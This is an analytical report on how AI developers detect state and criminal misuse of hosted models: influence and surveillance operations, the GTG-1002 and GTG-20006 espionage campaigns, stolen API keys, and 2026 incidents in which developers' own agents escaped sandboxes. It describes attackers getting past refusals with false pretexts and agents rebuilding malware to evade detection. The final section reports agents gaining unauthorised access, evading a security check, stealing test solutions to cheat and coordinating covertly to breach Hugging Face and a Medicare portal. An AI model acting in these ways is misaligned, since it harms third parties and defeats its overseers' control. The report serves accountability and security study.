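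Anthropic argues that it can intervene early because it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built", whereas a social media company usually sees one once its posts are circulating. One example is a surveillance platform that Anthropic attributes to S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and found no sign that the vendor had used the later stages against real people.

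The influence cases support the claim less well. Anthropic says it stopped the LKM network early, before it could build a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its sites were posting near-identical stories by September 11, 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network must have run for at least eleven more weeks. Dull content may explain its low readership better than a quick ban does. The Central African operator was already supplying a daily radio broadcast, and some of the Russian state media copy had aired.

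Anthropic also acknowledges that its visibility "ends once it's live". It knew that the Bangladeshi operator had generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, but it couldn't identify the channels that published the full output. In the Emirati case, the operator ghostwrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic had the text but couldn't confirm that it reached its intended audience. To find out, the company had to use public reporting and data from other platforms, much as an outside researcher would.

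### Surveillance tools that outlasted the ban

Surveillance leaves fewer public traces than propaganda, so the host's records matter more. Anthropic found a Chinese operation that compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders, and Tibetan and Falun Gong figures, using templates with a heading for leverage that officials could exploit. The people in such files would have no way of knowing about them. Anthropic could read the templates, and one user had identified themselves to Claude as an information security officer for the Chinese state.

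The Iranian propagandists in the table also revealed who they were. They registered using VPNs and foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation. Their documents also carried official footers. People say who they are to get better answers, and often forget that the company can read their conversations.

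A case in Mali shows that a ban can achieve little once someone has finished building. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a system for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three mobile networks and can recognise a person's voice across different cards. At the operator's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer requires a warrant.

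The dossiers come from a language model running on the agency's premises, with no connection to Claude. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that the ban stopped the design work but not the platform. Because Anthropic hosted Claude, it could discover the system and describe it publicly, but the intelligence service kept the code and the local model.

Some users were prepared for a ban. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, but also ran a self-hosted model and connected the software to it. A weapons team in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

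Access to every conversation didn't guarantee quick action either. In an operation that Anthropic links to Chinese police and state security, one user overcame Claude's refusal by rephrasing the request and got a list of ten private citizens to target for "control". In another part of the operation, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Two Iranian units used a total of 16 accounts. Before the accounts were closed, one unit released a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested social media users' identities, and the closures didn't remove it from browsers where it was already installed.

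### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case reports show what a few operators did. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to describe the larger population in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts and investigators found others. The researchers chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because enough was known about what their users had done.

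They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

The score adds its three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. With multiplication, an inexperienced user who accidentally made a working computer worm would score zero because there was no malicious intent. With addition, the case still scores above zero. The drawback is that a high score doesn't mean an attack was likely to succeed.

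Most users wanted help preparing attacks. In 574 accounts, or 69%, the user had Claude help develop tools, usually malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, spreading from one hacked computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30, fewer than some low-risk accounts, but had the maximum risk score of 100.

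These figures show that a host can observe activity that victims can't. A company under attack may detect an intruder on its network, but it can't see the weeks someone spent writing and disguising the malware beforehand. Pooling data from hundreds of accounts also let Anthropic see which kinds of request were associated with the most dangerous users, and it updated its classifiers accordingly.

The headline finding is less secure. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. To see how much it could matter, suppose that half of all attackers on Claude are low-risk throughout the year and half are higher-risk, and that Anthropic always catches 10% of the low-risk ones. If it catches 5% of the higher-risk attackers in the first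 half and 12.7% in the second, their share of the banned accounts goes from

5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 33% to 12.7 / (12.7 + 10) ≈ 56%,

with no change in the attackers at all. The invented numbers require detection to more than double, which may be too much for six months. But some improvement is likely, since finding dangerous users is the investigators' job.

The researchers also treat each account as one actor, so someone like the Bangladeshi operator could have counted as 29 actors if he had been in the sample. They don't report how many accounts belonged to state-linked groups, so the study is better evidence of how Claude is misused for hacking in general than of how governments misuse it.

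### If the operators had run the models themselves

Some of this work would still have come to public attention if the same people had used a model on their own hardware, because propaganda has to reach an audience. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 on fake obituaries and gravestones for the dissident Jie Lijian, more than two years before OpenAI published a ChatGPT user's description of the same campaign. X appears to have acted without OpenAI's help when it suspended the accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT data. According to the Chinese user's own reports, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi in the first few days.

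Journalists can also find surveillance companies. Forbidden Stories, an investigative network, described S2T's product in 2023, but only after finding a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Without a leak, the files on cardinals or the Malian interception system could have stayed secret for years, since only people working for the governments concerned saw them. The loss from self-hosting would therefore be much greater for surveillance than for propaganda.

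Tracing the operations would be harder even where someone noticed the posts. Outside researchers could have grouped many of LKM's fake news sites by their shared hosting and by articles published at the same time. They would not have seen the instructions telling the model to rewrite one story with opposite political slants. They would also have missed the Iranians' job titles, the Central African loyalty contracts and the Russian operators' reports to their bosses, because all of these would have stayed on the operators' machines. A seized computer or a defector might eventually reveal them.

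Outsiders also could not easily have worked out which model was involved, because the operators in Bangui told Claude to remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written. If users did this work with a downloaded model, its developer might never learn of it unless they also asked a hosted model for help, as the builders of the "Peer Review" tool did.

If an operator ran the model on a private server, some refusals would remain, because the developer trains them into the weights. The operator could try to get around them by rephrasing the request, modifying the model or switching to one that complies. On a hosted service, a refused request can also give investigators a lead, which it would not do on a private server. When ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the request stayed in the account's history, where investigators could read it.

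The developer would have no accounts to close. Social media companies could still delete posts, and hosting companies could take down fake sites. The developer could make its next model less willing to help, but the operators would already have the old one. Losing the ability to close accounts would matter, though perhaps less than the word "disrupted" suggests. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, the Kenyan one had already returned to OpenAI after an earlier ban, and the Takaichi campaign never depended on ChatGPT.

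If an intelligence service ran a closed model on its own premises to write dossiers without warrants, the developer would probably find out only if one of the service's employees told it. The developer could then threaten to withhold updates.

### Who can check the evidence

Readers of these reports can see only the prompts the companies choose to quote. In the October 2026 case, CNA noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many Russian and Iranian accounts there were or who was ultimately behind them.

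The companies' interests can also affect how they present a case. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned a campaign against the data centres its industry needs, along with false claims about its own product. OpenAI benefits if opposition to data centres looks partly foreign. However, it described the debate as legitimate and gave the operation the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, with most of the posts getting little or no engagement.

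Published indicators let outsiders check some of the findings. For the LKM network, Anthropic published a sample of the fake sites with their paired X accounts, and an identifier that ties them to one deployment. Researchers can look up the domains' registration dates, compare the articles and check whether the accounts appeared at the same time. The nearly 100 articles that Iranian operators placed under seven invented bylines are also public. Location settings on at least one platform showed that a persona's accounts were in Iran.

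Such checks can confirm that a network existed and that its parts were connected, but not who gave the orders or whether Claude or ChatGPT wrote a particular article. Anthropic attributes the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to UAE officials "with high confidence", and says that a file in the operator's system named senior officials as the intended recipients. A contractor could have written that file to impress a client. Anthropic may well have better evidence, but outsiders would have to trust its account.

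The Central African case is easier to trust because All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the radio station using its own sources. Anthropic says the reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

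## Espionage campaigns run through Claude, 2025 and 2026

The state-linked users described so far mostly used AI models for translation, editing or programming. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group also using Claude to carry out break-ins. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who abuse AI) and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. A year later, the company described GTG-20006, a Russian-linked operation. Microsoft had already investigated part of that operation from the victims' side, so it is easier to tell what Anthropic could add as the model's host.

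### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that the group had tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

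For each attack, a human entered a target into a program the group had built. The program divided the attack into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude Code, which used mostly publicly available security-testing tools. Claude looked for weaknesses in the target's systems and tested them. Where it got in, it collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The human operators decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to keep.

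Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round that by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities.

### What Anthropic learned from its own records

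Most of the details that made the case newsworthy came from Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary post originally said thousands per second. The company corrected this the next day, but readers had no way to check either figure.

This pace shows that no human was typing the requests. Anthropic argues that it also proves the model was working autonomously, but a simple script could reach three requests per second by assigning tasks to 30 copies of Claude that each sent a request every ten seconds. The request rate can't show whether Claude or the group's program was deciding what to do next.

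The timing of human input is better evidence. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, with five to twenty minutes of human involvement. If the shortest human times went with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, humans accounted for about 3–5% of the total time in these examples.

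For the whole operation, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and humans contributed 10–20% of the effort. It doesn't explain how it measured either. The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the program. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the program and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it would have missed work the group did by hand or with another company's model.

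The records also let Anthropic connect jobs that looked harmless separately. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 10,000 accounts doing security work belongs to an attacker, and that each job is twice as common among attackers as among honest testers. One such job raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker to only about 1 in 5,000. If the jobs are independent evidence, 14 of them raise it to about 62%:

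2¹⁴ / (2¹⁴ + 9,999) ≈ 0.62.

In practice, these steps aren't independent signs of an attack, because an honest tester also scans a system, finds a weakness and tries it. To tell an attacker from a tester, investigators would need other evidence, such as a list of 30 targets in different countries that no single client would have authorised.

Claude misled its operators by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and by presenting public information as important discoveries. Victims could not have discovered how often this happened, because their logs might record a failed login but not the confident report that led someone to try it. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since people had to check the results.

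Usage times helped somewhat with attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9 to 6, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The holiday is the stronger clue. He also said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking.

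### Detection after the intrusions had begun

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, and acknowledges that the operators' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. In testimony published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of AI, added that the group had invested heavily in network infrastructure to get around the company's safeguards and detection. The ten days cover only Anthropic's investigation after it noticed the activity. Neither account gives a starting date, so how long Anthropic took to notice is unknown.

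By then the group had entered several networks and taken data. In the database example, Claude had also created a hidden account for later use. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks. Only the victims could do that, so the warnings probably mattered more to them than the bans. Anthropic has not said how many of the 30 organisations it warned, or whether any had already found the intruders.

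In response to the case, Anthropic also improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's November report contained no indicators that other organisations could look for in their own networks, which was security researchers' first complaint. A consultant quoted by The Stack described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", and Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said it contained nothing defenders could act on.

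Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The indicators may have reached the companies best placed to use them, but an organisation without such an agreement could not check whether the group had attacked it too. Beaumont also said that defenders already had ways to detect the group's off-the-shelf tools. If he is right, a list of tools would have added little, though the addresses of the attackers' servers could still have been useful.

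The claim of autonomy drew more scepticism. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the case a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse everyone else. One explanation is that, by Anthropic's account, the group asked for small jobs under a false pretext, and a model may well agree to each one when it would refuse the whole attack. Anthropic also said that Claude's results were often wrong.

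Klein conceded much of the rest, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". For instance, Claude had to wait for a human to review its list of a target's systems before testing them. He thought the main change was scale, because the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic's headline called the campaign "AI-orchestrated", which suggests more autonomy than Klein described.

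Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed. She suggested publishing prompts, code samples and failures. This criticism is the hardest to answer because Anthropic holds that evidence and could have released some of it without naming a victim.

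Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motive. He told a senator worried by the report that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they govern, were playing him. Anthropic has an interest in convincing lawmakers that AI is dangerous, but it also had a commercial reason not to disclose that spies had used its product successfully.

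Later support for Anthropic's account has come mainly from Anthropic. Graham repeated the 80–90% estimate under oath in December 2025, which makes inventing it riskier but adds no new evidence. The politicians disagreed about what they had been told. When Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic to testify, the headline of the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous". At the hearing, a subcommittee chairman spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction".

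In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked the same way. That makes GTG-1002 more believable as an early example, but the account is still one company's reading of its own logs. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray sensibly argued that organisations should prepare for such attacks whatever the details of this one.

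### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and European governments, military intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator was a Russian speaker who called himself "JackPoterz".

The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most unusual practice was having AI agents monitor whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. When a human stepped in, it was mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

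Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, preliminary scans and attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the campaign as having "hit" more than 20, but the group may never have broken into some of them. In the confirmed thefts, the group took email from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

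It also attacked travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. By changing the settings that tell a guest's device where to find a website, the attackers could send the guest to their own servers. There they offered malware disguised as software updates or tried to trick the guest into giving them access to a Microsoft account.

Others had found these attacks before Anthropic published anything. The security firm ReliaQuest described them on July 23, 2026. Eight days later, Microsoft (2026) gave a fuller account and named the campaign CaptiveCrunch, after captive portals, the sign-in pages on guest networks. The table compares their findings with Anthropic's. The ReliaQuest column draws on *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues).

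| | ReliaQuest, July 23 | Microsoft, July 31 | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Methods resembled those of APT28, a Russian military intelligence group | A branch of Midnight Blizzard | A group that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard |
| How they got into the networks | Probably through exposed administration pages and weak passwords | Still under investigation; shared equipment suggested access to a common service | Administrators' credentials at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi |
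| Whom they wanted | Travelling employees in any industry | Midnight Blizzard usually targets governments, diplomats, NGOs and IT providers | Above all, people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers |
| Use of AI | Not mentioned | AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations | AI used throughout, including to rebuild malware |

Evidence from the victims' side revealed much about the campaign. Microsoft analysed the Windows malware, described the control panel from which the operators managed infected computers, and listed addresses and file signatures that others could search for. It had observed the hotel attacks since early May and related phishing since February. Microsoft could see more than most outsiders, though, because it supplies the operating system, the security software and many of the email accounts involved. Like Anthropic, it relied on central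 telemetry, but from the victims' machines and accounts.

ReliaQuest had less evidence. Capraro and colleagues could see little of what had happened on the hotel devices, so they gave their explanation of the break-ins only low to medium confidence. They didn't attribute the campaign to APT28 outright, because similar methods were the only connection. APT28 is also known as Forest Blizzard. OpenAI banned the group in 2024, and Microsoft had exposed a similar campaign by it in April 2026. Microsoft considered the resemblance but attributed the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard.

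Anthropic's records add most clearly to what is known about the attackers' aims. According to Anthropic, the operators combined stolen guest records with data from the devices to find the particular people they cared about. Capraro and colleagues saw traffic from finance, law, health care, energy and retail companies, and reasonably concluded that the attackers wanted corporate travellers in general. But the attack could reach every guest on a hotel network, so someone who saw only the affected companies could easily mistake the bystanders for the targets.

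Anthropic could also see from Claude's records that agents kept changing the malware automatically. Microsoft had noticed that the attackers were "rapidly iterating" on it, but that might have meant a large team of programmers.

Microsoft also thought one malicious script might have been written with an AI tool, because its comments thoroughly and consistently explained each choice. Such comments are weak evidence of AI use, since careful programmers write them too, and they don't show which model was used.

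Microsoft's broader statement about AI may draw on Anthropic's records, because Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration without specifying what either had contributed. Anthropic hasn't disclosed when it first noticed GTG-20006 or whether a tip from Microsoft led to the discovery, so the published accounts can't establish which company found the operation first.

Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts match in some details. The malware Microsoft analysed ran under the name "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's tools includes one called CloudSyncSvc. Both companies describe malware that froze security updates on infected computers. Anthropic also published indicators for this case, which it had not done for GTG-1002. Outsiders therefore have much better grounds for believing that GTG-20006 existed and worked roughly as described, though they still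 have only Anthropic's word for exactly how much of the work Claude did.

### Attackers with stolen API keys

An API key is a secret code that software sends with each request so the provider knows which customer to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests as that customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a growing criminal trade in these keys. Attackers can resell them or use them to run models at the owner's expense, and the activity looks like the owner's.

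In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, collected keys that customers had accidentally left in publicly available software and switched between them so that the requests blended in with each owner's normal use.

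The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list and took political party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications that included data on minors. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

Key theft weakens investigations that rely on an account's history. In a hypothetical case, an attacker spreads 10,000 requests a month evenly across 20 stolen keys, or 500 per key. If each key's owner sends 50,000 requests a month, the attacker adds only 1%, which is less than many businesses' normal variation. Sustained activity exposed GTG-1002, but no single account in this example would show much of the attacker's activity.

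The content of the requests still passes through the host. An attack on a political party would look out of place under an accounting firm's key, and a classifier could flag it without knowing whose key it was. Anthropic eventually found the hacktivist, although it doesn't explain how. Misuse is harder to detect when the key's owner does work that resembles hacking, as a security company does, or has a zero-retention contract.

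After spotting the misuse, the host has to disable the key and tell its owner, because banning the account would cut off an innocent customer. The attacker can move to another key in the meantime. The owner may be better placed than the host to notice the misuse, because a company knows what its software is supposed to do and can check its bill. But many of these companies had left their keys in public view, so they may not have been watching closely.

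Professional criminals exploited the same weakness. Hackers associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and automatically switched to a victim's keys after stealing them. In these cases the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

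### If the attackers had run the model themselves

If GTG-1002 had used the same model on its own servers, its victims could still have found the intrusions. The group used familiar tools, as Beaumont complained, and defenders already had ways to recognise them. But the victims might not have looked, because spies try to stay hidden and the group had apparently already passed its access to other teams. Most of the roughly 30 targets had no confirmed break-in. They might have seen some unusual scanning and forgotten it, since any large organisation sees scanning every day.

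The hotel attacks are the better example of what outsiders can detect. ReliaQuest and Microsoft could have found the fake websites, the malware and the control panel wherever the attackers ran their model. They would have found it harder to connect the break-ins at drone companies, the hotel attacks and the theft of identity records to one operation, though security firms do make such connections from shared servers and code.

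If the attackers had hosted the model themselves, its part in the attacks would probably have gone unnoticed, or remained a guess based on tidy code comments. The several operations per second seen on a victim's network could have come from an AI model or an ordinary scanning program. Nobody outside the group would have known that the model had invented passwords, or how long people had spent checking its work. Investigators could have learned more, but only by capturing a server. GTG-1002's framework had Claude write detailed notes on every phase of an attack, and a self-hosted model's notes would have been just as revealing.

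Without hosting the model, Anthropic would probably also have missed the full target list and the chance to warn people on it early. This is the strongest argument for hosting in these cases. Anthropic could see organisations that GTG-20006 was still planning to attack or had only scanned, whereas a security firm usually learns about a target once the attack has reached it. How much this early view helped is uncertain, because Anthropic hasn't published any case in which a warning prevented a break-in.

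If Anthropic had not hosted the model, it would also have had no accounts to ban. But even after the bans, GTG-1002 kept the program that Klein called the hardest part of the system, and could try to connect it to another model. According to Anthropic, publicly available attack programs now provide much of the same structure. The bans' effect depends on how much worse the replacement model is at the job.

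Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese spies to build something in-house, because a large American AI company was likely to catch them. She suggested that the group wanted publicity to send Washington a message. Graham's testimony that the group worked hard to avoid detection makes that less likely. The group may have judged Claude the best tool available and accepted the risk of being caught.

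Stolen access would remain a problem if companies hosted their own models. An intruder in a company's network could use its model to attack other organisations, much as ShinyHunters' associates used a victim's API key. Only that company's logs would contain the evidence. Anthropic could at least look for the same attacker behind several customers' keys, whereas companies with separate private models would each have to detect the intruder themselves.

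## Developers' own agents acting outside their limits, 2026

The cases in this section come from developers' internal use, training runs and tests, not from customer deployments. They involve agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' systems without permission. Nobody had directed them to, unlike in the espionage campaigns run through Claude.

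Developers present these cases as lessons from use, and they had nearly complete records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The records contained no customer conversations, so the privacy limits that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 presumably mattered little. If full records were enough for a developer to notice trouble quickly, OpenAI should have done so here.

### A long-running model in limited internal use

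In its July 2026 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Staff had limited, monitored access to it. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted its results on GitHub.

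OpenAI could stop its model and quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Several later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

On another task, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked it, the model evaded the check and said so, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that such a sequence can look unacceptable as a whole even when each step looks acceptable.

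OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This result is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI gave no counts and a model may not repeat its earlier behavior in a replay. OpenAI then resumed limited access.

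OpenAI published this account on July 20 and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since access resumed several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into another company. The post was about internal use of the model, but the break-in had happened during tests, where OpenAI did much less of this monitoring.

### The Hugging Face break-in

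Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused some.

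Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the language models it used to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

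OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on July 19 in OpenAI's research systems, which agents were also attacking. Investigators saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company again.

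Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials. Its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could therefore match their records, and OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21. The initial alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover their involvement, although the server name could eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI.

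### The Medicare portal and other break-ins

In Australia, the victim didn't notice the breach at all. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in November, so its timeline doesn't rely only on OpenAI's account. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Officials said the portal held aggregate statistics rather than patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

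OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, it emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

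OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. Still, this case is better evidence for the value of a developer's records than the Hugging Face one, because without them the break-in might never have been discovered. OpenAI says it searched past runs for similar behaviour after the Hugging Face incident, so that incident probably prompted the review, and Hugging Face's alertness probably helped to reveal this break-in.

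Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a brief mention in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article says people regard the Gemini case as the first of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest evaluation seems to predate it.

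### Warnings that OpenAI already had

The table gives the detection times for OpenAI's agents. The "software store" was an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, and the agents also used it as a message board.

| What the agents did | Date (2026) | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | From what record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages in the software store | From May 12 | An internal OpenAI team | Around May 26 | The team observed an agent doing it |
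| Entered the Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI | By August 12 | Review of past runs |
| Took administrator control of the software store | June 26 | OpenAI | July 5 | An alert after an outage, then the store's accounts and settings |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | Credentials that matched Hugging Face's |
| Spread through OpenAI's research systems | July 19 | OpenAI | July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity |

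People at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and learned about the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The scan may have looked less alarming because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers.

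A week later, the agents' heavy use of the software store took it offline. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, shut the store down and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on July 7, and within a day agents had reached the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

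The Medicare case looks more like a problem of volume. At one minute each, a person would need about 1,900 years to read a billion runs, so software has to read them, and someone has to decide what it should look for.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate knowing what the agents had done, and the June alert shows that a warning can reach people without stopping anything. A new rule addresses this more directly by requiring staff to pause the activity when the most severe alerts go off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

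Agents had time to do damage even when they were detected promptly. On July 19, the first shutdowns came about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI's records were more useful once someone knew where to look. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs in a sandbox the agents had used. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions.

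Three outside researchers could also read the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

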